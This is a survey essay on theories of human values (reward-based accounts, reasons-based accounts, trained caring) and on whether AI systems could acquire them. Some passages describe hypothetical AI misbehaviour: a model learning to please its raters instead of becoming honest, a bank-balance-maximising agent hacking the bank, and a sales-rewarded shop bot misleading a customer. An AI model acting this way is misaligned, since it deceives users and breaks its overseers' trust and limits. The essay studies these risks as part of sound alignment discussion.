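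People's wants conflict. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it. In a game called Less Is More, a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and receives the treats on the tray she does *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five even though they understand the rule. Judging by their choices alone, we would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. The experimenters did not report how the children felt about the outcome, but Sotala presumes they were not happy.

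People's choices also don't show what an experience is like for them. Wanting something and liking it depend on different processes in the brain, and some treatments suppress one without affecting the other. Someone who keeps checking the news at midnight may want to do it without enjoying it. Sotala thinks such a want should count for less than one that comes with liking.

He adds that a preference alone doesn't show how it might change or give guidance in new circumstances. American law traditionally gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Landowners lost little, and everyone gained the possibility of air travel. But nobody could have worked that out from a preference for owning the sky without knowing why landowners cared about the air over their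 fields. De Font-Reaulx's scorpion raises the same difficulty.

An economist could answer these last two complaints by adding a theory of how preferences change. But that theory would have to explain what produces preferences, and Sotala wanted to supply such an explanation.

He starts from evolution. No animal can observe how many descendants it will leave, so it cannot learn from that directly. Natural selection instead favoured animals that found rewarding the things that tended to go with leaving descendants, such as food. Play may be another of these things. Researchers simulated creatures that could do nothing useful for the first half of their lives, and found that the best reward function for them rewarded practising simple skills during that time.

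The animal then has to learn which situations tend to lead to reward, which means learning a value function. This works only if it treats similar situations alike, so Sotala expects brains to form concepts that group situations by their prospects of reward. He points to a program that DeepMind trained to play Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, its internal representations of two quite different-looking screens could be close together if the prospects of reward were about equally good.

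Sotala defines human values as concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, and that she comes to value for their own sake. He suggests that the brain stores at least part of its value function as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a concept. These feelings spread much as the values in a value function do. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, later grow anxious about any occasion on which a friend might suggest the zoo, and then about whatever leads to those occasions.

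A girl's parents might be warm to her whenever she owns up to something, and honesty might gradually come to feel good to her. According to Sotala, honesty is an intrinsic value for her if that feeling lasts after the warmth stops, and an instrumental value if it fades.

Sotala acknowledges several gaps in his account. He had not yet considered the neuroscience in depth, and the brain may contain several reinforcement mechanisms where he describes one. The account is also not yet specific enough to make new predictions, which is a serious weakness because nearly any value will fit it after the fact. It also does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, which was the first fault he found with preferences.

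### The infant and the juice

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the best-known version of the view, shard theory. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of online essays, assumes that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out more or less blank. In this account, the cortex learns by predicting what the senses will register next, and reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led up to it.

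The main example is an infant who likes juice. At first he only waves his arms about. One day a waving arm brings a juice pouch to his mouth, sugar reaches his tongue, and innate circuitry releases a reward. The reward strengthens what his brain was doing just beforehand, so he becomes a little more likely to reach out when he sees a pouch in front of him. Another day the pouch is behind him. If he happens to turn round, he sees it, grabs it and drinks, and the reward strengthens turning round as well. He gradually learns a collection of tricks for getting juice, each tied to circumstances like those in which it worked.

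Meanwhile he is learning to predict that pouches come out of the fridge and that his mother can open it. Once he can imagine what an action will lead to, the tricks begin to affect his plans. He considers toddling to the kitchen, foresees juice, and so finds the plan more attractive. Pope and Turner call the tricks together a juice *shard*, meaning an influence on choice that reward has built up and that certain contexts trigger.

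An adult has many shards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner worked, gives friendship as an example. Seeing a friend smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Pope and Turner compare the combined effect of several active shards to an auction, in which each shard adds weight to some plans and takes it away from others.

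Schwartz defined values as goals that hold across situations, but shards may hold only in some. The girl might be honest with her parents and happily lie to her brother, if she was never rewarded for owning up to him. Many people are like that. But people also extend a value to cases where they were never rewarded for it, for instance after reading an argument, and shard theory offers less explanation of such top-down influences.

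One of the essays, *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the infant ends up wanting juice, not the burst of reward that followed it. This would explain why people who know that electrodes in the brain could give them intense pleasure don't seek the operation. Critics reply that people already chase artificial rewards on an enormous scale. That is true, but most people who crave heroin have taken it before, as shard theory would predict.

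Pope and Turner also argue that evolution could not have put most values in directly. A child's ideas of death or fairness form through learning, and where they form in the brain is unpredictable, so genes could not specify a circuit that connects to them. Genes can, however, specify a response to sugar on the tongue. Geoffrey Miller has objected that values are partly heritable, and twin studies do find this for political attitudes. Turner responds to this kind of evidence that mathematical ability is heritable too, though genes presumably don't encode mathematical knowledge. Genes may affect how readily particular regions of the brain learn. This would explain the heritability of political attitudes without a gene for conservatism, but it also means that two people with the same rewards and experiences could end up with different values.

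The brain of the lamprey, a primitive fish, offers some support for the auction model. Different regions of its brain send signals for fleeing, mating or tracking prey, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest one through. But friendship is far more complex than these behaviors, and Pope and Turner do not specify which neurons would make up a friendship shard, or how anyone would count a person's shards.

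### A steering system with social drives

Juice is an easy case because innate circuitry can detect sugar, but a friend's happiness is harder to detect. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks people care about one another only because they evolved social drives.

Byrnes (revised 2026), in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, divides the brain in two. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, begins life producing more or less random output. Genes specify the circuits of the *steering subsystem*, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It gives us goosebumps when we are cold and sends the learning subsystem its rewards. A squirrel and a person have vaguely similar learning subsystems, but the squirrel's steering subsystem rewards burying nuts and the person's may reward high social status. In the same way,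 one program can learn either chess or Go, depending on which game its rewards come from.

Goals are different from innate drives. The goal of getting out of debt, for example, grows out of innate drives together with everything a person has learned about owing money. It is not itself an innate drive, because nothing in the steering subsystem represents debt.

Byrnes writes that he has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths very well. Such people can correctly answer quiz questions about honour and justice, but honour and justice don't motivate them. He infers that they lack some of the usual social drives and that intelligence cannot replace those drives. A woman who is told that she ought to put pebbles in her ears will keep asking why until she hears a reason that involves something she already cares about.

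It does not follow from this that moral values are *nothing but* products of reward. Judging a belief by its origin is called the genetic fallacy. A boy may believe that 7 is prime because a teacher once praised him for saying so, but 7 is still prime. Similarly, we can't tell whether honesty is worth caring about from how the girl came to care about it. Byrnes avoids the fallacy by limiting his claim to motivation and taking no position on whether there are moral facts. Those who add that people do not discover values in the world need a further argument, since a reward might have drawn the girl's attention to a good reason for honesty that already existed.

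Byrnes also has to explain how innate circuitry could reward kindness when the idea of another person's happiness forms in the learning subsystem. He sketches an answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). Simple detectors in the brainstem send a signal in response to faces and voices. Other parts of the brain learn which thoughts tend to accompany that signal, so eventually just thinking of a friend sets it off. The signal briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings. If a woman is imagining Ahmed's pleasure at that moment, her steering subsystem can respond to the feeling as his and not hers. She finds his pleasure rewarding if she likes him and his misery rewarding if she hates him. Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want others to like them, because it is most active at moments such as eye contact, when Ahmed's pleasure often comes from thinking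 about her.

Byrnes calls the background picture of two subsystems rock-solid, but the particular social drives speculative and oversimplified at best. A scientist in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's two-part picture a remarkable synthesis, though that scientist had proposed a related idea in 2016. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes the related claim that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for norms, and argues that a cultural explanation fits the evidence better. According to *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and norms have spread that way. Both sides could accept this, since a child may find approval rewarding because of an innate drive or because approval has so often come with food and comfort.

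### Reward as evidence about oneself

In 2024 the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed instead that a person has values she knows only imperfectly, and that rewards are evidence from which she learns about them. People often say that they thought they wanted something, tried it and found that they didn't. Wentworth and Lorell take such remarks literally, as reports of a mistaken belief about oneself.

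In one example, a man tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. Then someone tells him that they are ant larvae. He pictures them squirming and lowers his estimate of how good they are. Someone else tells him that they are very healthy. This gives him no pleasure, but he raises his estimate because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he reflects that he would feel disgust at any insect in his mouth, whatever his values were. He decides that the disgust is weak evidence about what he values, and partly returns to his first opinion.

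The two accounts of reward differ on that last step. Suppose a man comes home elated from his first three choir rehearsals, then discovers that the tablets he has been taking make everyone who takes them elated in the evenings.

If reward reinforces behaviour, a man who goes to choir stores a number for how much going is worth. The number starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new reward, with elation counting as 1 and a flat evening as 0. If reward instead informs him about his values, he has a degree of belief that he values singing, which starts at 50%. He expects to feel elated after 80% of rehearsals if he values singing and after 20% if he doesn't.

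| What has happened | Reward reinforces: stored worth of choir | Reward informs: belief that he values singing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 50% |
| One elated evening | 0.50 | 80% |
| Two elated evenings | 0.75 | 94% |
| Three elated evenings | 0.88 | 98% |
| He learns about the tablets | 0.88 | 50% |
| He stops taking them, and the next rehearsal is flat | 0.44 | 20% |

Learning about the tablets doesn't change the rewards he has already had, so the stored worth stays the same, and he should feel as drawn to the hall as ever on the next choir night. But if the three evenings were only evidence, the tablets explain them away, and his enthusiasm should disappear at once, before he sings again. Psychologists test for this kind of difference in rats and people by changing what an outcome is worth and watching how they behave before they next receive it.

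The contrast is sharpest with this very simple kind of reinforcement. Pope and Turner could say that the man also dislikes being fooled by a drug and that this dislike now outweighs the pull of the choir, but they would still expect the pull to be there.

Understanding why something felt good seems to remove the desire for it in some cases but not others. A former smoker can know exactly how nicotine produced his pleasure and still crave a cigarette. But a woman who loved a novel on holiday may decide that her enjoyment came mostly from the holiday, and feel no urge to read the sequel.

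Byrnes objected that talking about learning *about* one's values implies a settled fact that one's beliefs gradually approach. He thinks that people's desires shift as they learn and think, without converging on a fixed point. Another reader asked where values come from, as opposed to beliefs about them. Wentworth replied that "human values" covers many things, and that some of a person's estimates may correspond to something real while others do not. He conceded that nobody yet understands what that correspondence would be. So he and Lorell can explain how the girl might find out that honesty matters to her, but not how it came to matter.

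### Whether a machine would need rewards or drives

Sotala wanted a machine that learns about a person's values. It would work out what she finds rewarding, map the feelings she associates with her concepts, and use the map to predict what she would think of situations she has never encountered. If it considered rewriting her brain to make her easier to please, it would first check whether she would approve, given her present values. The machine would not need drives like hers, but its designers would have to give it some reason to act on the map.

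Pope and Turner hope a machine can acquire values that people find acceptable. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, introduced shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training shares with human learning within a lifetime. Turner argues that humans are the only general intelligence known to develop such values, and that rewards acting on a learning brain produced them. Developers also control a machine's rewards far more fully than parents control a child's. If he is right, a suitable schedule of rewards could be enough to give a machine these values.

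A reward strengthens whatever led to it, which may not be what the developer intended. When a machine is rewarded for admitting a mistake, the reward may strengthen a concern for honesty or skill at pleasing whoever gives out the rewards. The girl's parents face the same problem, but they can often tell which one they have strengthened because they know more than she does. People might not be able to tell with a machine more capable than they are.

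Byrnes thinks that whether a machine learns human values depends on the drives its developers give it, and that they will probably choose badly. He expects them to include curiosity, because a machine probably cannot become intelligent without it. He also expects them to invent drives that no animal has had, such as one to increase a bank balance, because these are easy to program and work well for a while. A machine with that drive would be useful until it became clever enough to raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking into the bank. He expects developers to leave out sympathy and guilt, because intelligence does not require them and nobody yet knows how the brain produces them.

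Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, treats human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions produce agents that are not ruthless. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he writes that it is an open question which reward function, if any, would make a machine care about people for their own sake.

The sociopaths somewhat support his view, though his evidence about them is partly anecdotal. If they had an ordinary upbringing, they received praise and blame like other children, and it did not make them care. A developer can avoid that problem by making praise itself a machine's reward. Programming a reward for other people being well and happy is much harder, because the program would need a way to detect this, and a smile or a high rating can be false.

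If Wentworth and Lorell's account also held for a machine, rewards would help the machine find out what it valued, but its developers would first have to give it values in some other way.

Language models are an awkward case for all sides of this debate because they learn mostly from text. During pretraining, a model only learns to predict what comes next and gets no reward for good conduct. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, compares later training to sculpting a block of marble, because most of the model's internal structure has already formed during pretraining.

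Shard theory allows for prediction, because the infant's brain also learns to predict. But the infant learns from prediction and reward together from the start, and he likes juice long before he has any idea of honesty. A language model has trained on countless descriptions of honest people, liars and reformed liars before its first reward. When developers then reward honest answers, they may be strengthening one of many characters the model can already imitate, rather than building a concern for honesty from simple pleasures, as would happen in the infant.

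## The view that values are reasons a learner can come to understand

The text that a language model learns from includes examples of honest people and liars, along with many explanations of why honesty matters, such as that friends need to be able to rely on each other's word. Some philosophers think that to value something is to see reasons to protect, pursue or honour it. On their view, a child comes to value honesty by understanding the reasons for it, and anything else that can follow those reasons could come to value it too.

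If this view is right, a machine would need to be good at working out what matters and why to learn human values, but it might not need a body, a childhood or a drive for company. The view also implies that a change in someone's values can be an improvement. A girl who stops lying because she has understood that lies damage people's trust has learned something, whereas on the preference view she has only come to rank honesty higher.

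### Valuing and wanting

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has asked how valuing something differs from merely wanting it. Like many others, he thinks that valuing involves a range of dispositions. A woman who values her marriage might turn down a job abroad for its sake. She worries when it is going badly, and if a plan would hurt her husband, she counts that as a reason against it. A man who wants a cigarette need not have any such attitude to smoking.

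Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, emphasises that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. They love their children, respect their opponents and feel awe at mountains, and none of these is just a stronger or weaker desire. A person's responses to something they value also have to fit together. If parents were proud of their son's exam results but unconcerned when he was in danger, we would doubt that they valued him at all.

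According to Suikkanen's *Buck-Passing Accounts of Value*, T. M. Scanlon thinks that a good thing is one whose other properties give people reasons to value it. A friendship might be good because the friends are loyal and make each other laugh. Its goodness is not something added to the loyalty and laughter, so someone who understands why those are worth cherishing understands why the friendship is good.

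Charles Taylor's idea of strong evaluation connects this to choice. People sometimes choose by what they feel like, as with flavours of ice cream, but at other times they judge the options as noble or base, deep or shallow. The girl may think it would be cowardly to blame the cat for the broken cup, however badly she wants to. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) takes from Taylor its definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". Its example is someone choosing a restaurant where she can catch up with a dear friend. She needs one that is open and wants one where they can talk intimately, but only the second criterion reflects a value.

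### Concepts that describe and judge at once

"Cowardly" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one we use to describe something and judge it at the same time. "Cruel" is another, because when we call an act cruel we indicate roughly what somebody did and also condemn it. "Good" and "wrong" are thin concepts because we use them to judge something without saying much about what it is like.

To apply the word "cruel" to new cases, a learner has to understand what people object to when they call something cruel, such as indifference to another person's suffering or enjoyment of it. Nobody could learn this from a list of painful acts, because a dentist who drills a tooth causes pain and is not cruel, while a father who refuses to speak to his son for a week may be very cruel without touching him. This gives some support to the view that learning a value means learning reasons. But an atheist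 can learn to use "blasphemous" quite accurately by working out what believers object to, without being bothered by blasphemy himself. So mastering a thick concept such as cruelty or blasphemy requires learning about a value, but it is less clear that it requires acquiring one.

Preferences are among the least specific kinds of evaluation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that a preference might reflect what someone tends to choose, what she likes or what she judges best overall. The paper argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a machine which learns only the preferences will generalise badly to new options. Even with an ordinary value like helpfulness, judging an action means estimating what the other person was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it.

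The paper therefore suggests modelling a decision in three stages. Suppose a woman can stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. First she evaluates the options by each value separately, so staying is better for freedom and leaving is better for security. Then she tries to weigh the values against each other in this situation. Finally she acts on the resulting ranking. The second stage may fail because she can't say that either option is better. This does not make them equally good. If they were, the offer of a slightly larger flat abroad should make leaving the better option, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function has to give each option a number, so it can represent a preference or a tie but not her inability to rank the options.

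The paper suggests that a machine could learn the values used in the first stage by imitating human text, because language models may pick up much of the meaning of words like "helpful" this way. In 2024 it also described language models as reasoning too unreliably to serve on their own as models of human thinking. That assessment is out of date, because language models have become far better at reasoning since then.

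### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also proposes that developers should aim to make a machine meet the standards appropriate to its role, rather than satisfy somebody's preferences. We similarly expect a translator to meet the standards of good translation, whatever she happens to want that day.

The paper argues that developers already do something like this without calling it that. When they train language models on people's ratings, they ask raters how well an answer follows the instructions, or whether it is truthful or harmful, and seldom ask which answer the raters would personally enjoy. The ratings are evidence about a standard, and the machine learns an approximation of it from them. For a limited task, such as planning a trip, a single score may be good enough, because people are usually willing to trade time against comfort.

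A general assistant needs a richer standard, and the paper sketches how a good assistant would behave. It would not assume that it knows what its user wants. It would help the woman deciding whether to emigrate to understand her options, without pretending to know which was best. It would recognise that a person's values can matter more than her latest request, and it would let those values change without manipulating them. It would also respect other people, so it might try to talk an angry user out of hurting someone and would refuse to help him do it.

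This partly answers De Font-Reaulx's question about the smoker who doesn't know how dangerous smoking is. A good assistant would presumably tell him the risks and leave the decision to him. That answer depends on what assistants ought to do, so inferring his preferences more precisely would not have produced it.

People disagree about what makes a good assistant, and a person can be excellent at a bad role, such as collecting debts for a loan shark. The paper responds that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its standards. This is reasonable, but most of the difficulty lies in the politics of reaching agreement. People can also fill a role well without caring about its purpose, as many bored waiters do. Similarly, a developer who taught a machine the norms of assistance would have given it an understanding of what to do, and perhaps a habit of doing it, without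 necessarily making it care about the purpose of assistance.

### Asking people what they attend to

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to find out people's values in enough detail to guide a chatbot. They thought single words were too vague, since two people who both say they value honesty may attend to different things when they choose what to say. They therefore defined a value as a set of things a person attends to together when making a certain kind of choice, and sees attending to as part of living well. Under this definition, honesty covers several values, three of which they described.

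| Kind of honesty | What the person attends to |
|---|---|
| Epistemic humility | How strong the evidence is, and where her own knowledge runs out |
| Honest exchange | How the other person could misunderstand her, and openings for them to give their own view |
| Embodied authenticity | Whether her words feel true to her, even when they are risky to say |

They recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, and a third user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

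A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot might ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect, or about a time they had lived by it, or about someone they admired for doing so. It kept asking what the person (or the person they admired) had paid attention to, and wrote the result on a "values card", which the participant could edit. Of all participants, 97% ended up with a card, including most of those who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

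Klingefjord and colleagues then compared the values. They call one value wiser than another, in a given context, if a person who had learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second. The first might clarify what was really important about the second, or balance it against something else that matters. GPT-4 wrote short stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, contained 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop.

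They used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, to find the wisest values. If one participant thinks A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A, then D gets some credit from both judgements, whereas a simple vote would count only the second.

Participants mostly liked the process. About 89% felt that it represented them well, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly on the graph, including people whose value others had judged less wise. Three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also ran two consultations on pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on each other's, each with a representative sample of 300 Americans. The interviews scored higher on every question the researchers compared. An earlier public consultation on pol.is had produced principles such as "The AI should be fun",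 which give a machine very little guidance.

This is good evidence that people will accept such a process, but weaker evidence that it discovers their values. A participant may approve a card because a fluent chatbot has shown her something attractive. GPT-4 also wrote the stories, and was instructed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this could have swayed people's judgements.

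Two other results are weaker than they first appear. Participants endorsed cards from other questions about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). The researchers take this as a sign that the values generalise, but a program had already picked out cards that resembled the participant's own value. The researchers also found that "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among people who said they had had or considered an abortion, rose in the ranking as more judgements came in. They suggest that the method brings expertise to the top without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts are, which is an attractive idea but is based on only one value and one question.

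One participant wrote that life is sacred to God and that the girl would be committing murder. Under the top value in the religious part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", ChatGPT would consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and her conscience. Many people who disagree about abortion could accept this way of talking to her, but it leaves out the participant's main point. Klingefjord and colleagues try to filter out ideology, meaning statements that aim to justify one social or political order over another. The belief that unborn life is sacred may serve that purpose, but it also looks like a clear example of something a person honours for its own sake. Some of the agreement they found may therefore come from leaving such beliefs out of the values cards.

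### Putting the reasons into the model

The same researchers later joined many others in a broader proposal, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that both AI systems and institutions need "thick models of value", which represent a value together with its justification and its connections to other values. A ranking of preferences alone would show the abolition of slavery only as a change in what people wanted, and would leave out the abolitionists' reasons, which most people now accept.

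Edelman and colleagues also find written principles inadequate. Suppose a constitution tells a machine to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help him pass, refusing might help him learn, and explaining the ideas without giving answers might do some of both. The word "helpful" doesn't specify which to choose, so the machine has to rely on patterns from its training.

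They describe several ways to add the missing structure. Designers could exclude anything that people want only as a means, such as wealth. They could require a value or norm to have a real connection with how people live, such as having come out of a moral difficulty that somebody faced. They could test whether something stays worthwhile from many points of view, as honesty tends to. Or they could accept a new value only if it improves on an old one. When honesty conflicts with tact, for example, respect for the listener may be a more comprehensive value that explains when each should come first. The girl with the scratchy jumper could use it to see why "I love the blue" was a good answer.

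Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical and that few implementations exist. Their criticism of text also seems too sweeping. Developers can explain in a constitution why a machine should be helpful, and train a model on the explanation as well as the rule. The exam case shows that a bare principle is not enough, but it doesn't show that the reasons must be expressed in a formal structure rather than in ordinary sentences.

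### Being told what is right

If values are reasons, then a learner who has only been told what is right should be missing something. Philosophers have tested this idea with cases of moral testimony, in which one person accepts a moral claim on another's word. In the best-known case, given by Alison Hills in 2009, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a normally reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

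Many people find this odd, although nobody would object to her asking her friend the way to the station. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, adds that Eleanor may properly trust her friend on whether animals can suffer, and may take moral advice if she assesses it critically. Hills is troubled by pure moral testimony, in which the friend gives a verdict without reasons and Eleanor adopts it.

Hills allows that Eleanor may come to *know* that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she lacks understanding. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) compares her to someone who knows a formula in physics without really understanding it. For Hills, moral understanding is a set of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. Eleanor lacks these abilities, so if someone offers her an egg, a leather belt or a steak grown in a laboratory, she will have to ask her friend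 again. According to *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, Hills thinks that a virtuous person is her own moral compass, whereas someone who relies on testimony merely has access to one.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) replies that people rely on each other's moral judgement all the time and are right to do so. For example, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money. They ask a friend, because their own interest in the answer may be distorting their judgement. A journalist going somewhere dangerous asks a friend whether not telling her family would amount to lying. Anna tries hard to be polite but can't always tell when an email is rude, so she checks with someone who can.

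The last case matters because Sliwa thinks that seeing whether something is rude or unfair is partly a skill, which people develop with practice. She compares it to learning to read X-rays. A junior doctor defers to a more experienced colleague about which white blotches on a film indicate disease, and after enough films she starts to see this for herself. Deferring can therefore be a way of learning. Sliwa attributes the oddness of the troubling cases to features other than deference. A man who has to phone a friend to find out whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is shockingly ignorant about morality, and he would be just as ignorant if his friend didn't answer.

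Later work has not settled the matter. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), accepts Hills's claim that testimony gives only knowledge, but denies that this makes relying on it bad. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can give understanding too, when the speaker and listener cooperate and the listener does not simply defer. In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva (2022) thinks a moderate suspicion of moral testimony is justified, but that every major explanation of that suspicion has failed, including the one that appeals to understanding.

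Suppose a furniture shop uses a machine to answer customers, and its developers tell it only that it is wrong to say something is in stock when it isn't. A customer asks whether her sofa will arrive by Friday. The machine has information that the sofa is on a delayed ship, but it replies, truthfully, that most sofas arrive within a week. This answer is consistent with what the developers told it but still misleads her. On Hills's account, the machine has at best a piece of moral knowledge. If it had understood that customers make plans based on what it tells them, it could have worked out that the misleading answer was wrong for the same reason as lying about what is in stock.

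On Sliwa's account, the machine did nothing wrong by accepting its developers' word, but it should have asked about the doubtful case. If its training rewarded it for sales, it had particular reason to ask, since its judgement might then be biased like the couple's. A machine that receives thousands of such verdicts might also learn to spot misleading answers, as the junior doctor learns to read X-rays. Hills could accept much of this, because her complaint is about mature adults who can think about moral questions for themselves. A machine that can't yet do so reliably may be more like a child, who should often take her parents' word.

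### Seeing a reason without being moved by it

Language models can often explain why a misleading answer is wrong and apply the explanation to a new case. If moral understanding consists of the abilities Hills lists, a machine that did this reliably would have it. But so would a con artist who can explain why trust matters to his victims and uses his conclusions about new cases to rob them. Like Byrnes's sociopaths, he seems to grasp the reasons for a value without being moved by them.

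Svavarsdóttir's account of valuing in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (2020) allows for such people. She treats valuing something for its own sake as a conative attitude, closer to wanting and striving than to believing. This attitude underlies a person's stable tendencies to act and feel in certain ways. She suggests that people find out whether something has basic value by getting clear about what it is like and then seeing whether they respond to it. The trickster could complete the first step and still not respond.

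Defenders of the reasons view can reply that he doesn't fully understand. He grasps that his victims treat honesty as a reason, but he doesn't see it as a reason for *him*. Similarly, we might say that a man who can explain why a joke is funny but has never been amused doesn't fully understand humor. On this reply, someone who fully understood why cruelty is wrong would be disturbed by it and try to stop it, because seeing something as a reason to act involves some readiness to act. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa also argues that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. Someone who has been humiliated may understand something about humiliation that she couldn't have learned from an explanation.

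The reply is plausible, but it means the view gives much less reason to hope that machines can learn human values. If understanding means being able to follow and apply reasons, a machine may well understand and still not care. If understanding also includes being moved by those reasons, even good explanations from a machine don't show that it understands. Defenders of the view would need to show that following reasons well enough tends to produce caring, and cases like the trickster suggest that it sometimes doesn't.

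Depression raises a similar problem. A depressed woman may see as clearly as ever why her friends matter and feel no inclination to answer their calls. A defender can say that her understanding would normally move her to answer and that the illness is preventing it. This is believable because she cared about her friends for years before she fell ill. A machine that explains values well but isn't moved by them may have no such history, and then it would be hard to tell whether something was blocking its concern or whether it never had any.

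## The view that values are a trained caring that machines may lack

The depressed woman's friends can believe that she still values them because they remember the years when she showed it. Some philosophers think that nobody has values without roughly this kind of history. On their view, to value something is to care about it, and people learn to care through an upbringing in which others praise and scold them, set an example, and make them do things before they can see the point. Explanations help only people whom this training has prepared. So a machine might know every reason for honesty and still not value it, because its training never taught it to care.

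The view goes back to Aristotle, but one of the neatest arguments for it comes from Ryle's 1958 paper on why "I've forgotten the difference between right and wrong" is a bad excuse.

### Forgetting the difference between right and wrong

Ryle found it ridiculous for a man to say that he once learned the difference between right and wrong but has forgotten it. He wanted to know why, since people forget plenty of important things. Doyle (2020), in *Remembering what is right*, stresses that Ryle thought the word "forget" does not apply to the difference between right and wrong at all, not just that the man's claim was unlikely.

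Ryle considered whether the man could have lost a stock of facts about which acts are duties and which are offences. People might remember those facts because daily life keeps repeating them, just as everything in early December reminds them that Christmas is coming. But then forgetting them would be rare, not ridiculous. A sailor who spent the autumn alone at sea might well lose track of Christmas, but we can't make sense of his forgetting whether cruelty is wrong.

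The man does not seem to have lost a skill. Skills improve with use and grow rusty without it, as when a person forgets her Latin, but conscience does not seem to work this way. Ars Docendi's *Understanding Understanding*, a teacher's essay on Ryle's paper, points out that golfers practise their swing at a driving range, but nobody goes to a range to practise right and wrong. People do become more callous over the years, but not because they are out of practice.

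Ryle thought that an educated taste came closer to knowing right from wrong. It would be strange for someone to know good wine or poetry from bad and not care more for the good, just as it would be strange for someone to know that he had done wrong and feel no shame or regret. But taste is a kind of expertise that many people lack, whereas we expect everyone to know right from wrong. It would also be a pity, though not absurd, if a man let his taste in poetry lapse.

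Ryle concluded that someone who has learned the difference between right and wrong has learned to take certain things seriously, and that this knowledge includes "an inculcated caring". The caring can involve different feelings, since the same person may be ashamed of her own lie, indignant at someone else's and full of admiration for a friend who owns up. *‘An Inculcated Caring’* (2022) presents this knowledge as a third kind, which Ryle thought was not reducible to knowing that, knowing how or a combination of the two. It also explains why the man's excuse fails, since becoming less conscientious makes someone a somewhat different person, while letting her Latin go rusty only leaves her less equipped.

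Doyle sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Moral knowledge always comes with some motivation to act on it.
2. If a kind of knowledge always comes with motivation, nobody can lose it by forgetting.
3. So nobody can lose moral knowledge by forgetting.

The second step has a long history. Aristotle said that people can forget knowledge that rests on reasoning alone, but not practical wisdom. Thomas Aquinas explained that practical wisdom involves appetite as well as knowledge, so forgetfulness does not directly remove it, though passions may corrupt it.

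### McGrath's reply

The philosopher Sarah McGrath thinks the puzzle has a different solution. In *Forgetting the difference between right and wrong*, McGrath (2015) criticises several proposed solutions, including Ryle's, and defends a new one. She developed the case in a later book, *Moral Knowledge* (McGrath 2019), which argues that people gain and lose moral knowledge in the same ways as their ordinary knowledge of the world, and that they can lose it by forgetting. On her view, the absurdity lies in the man *saying* that he has forgotten.

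The second step of Ryle's argument looks weak. If moral knowledge requires both a belief and some caring, then people can lose it by losing either one, and they can lose a belief by forgetting it. A landlord who wants to treat his tenants fairly might work out one year that a clause in his lease is unfair, then forget this and sign the same lease the next year, even though he still cares just as much about fairness.

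Some things can also be true of a man although he can't sensibly say them, such as that he is asleep. A woman who has forgotten her Latin can tell that she has, because she opens her Virgil and can't read it. A man who had lost his grasp of right and wrong would have no such test, because he would judge his own conduct with the same faulty judgement and would probably find nothing wrong with it.

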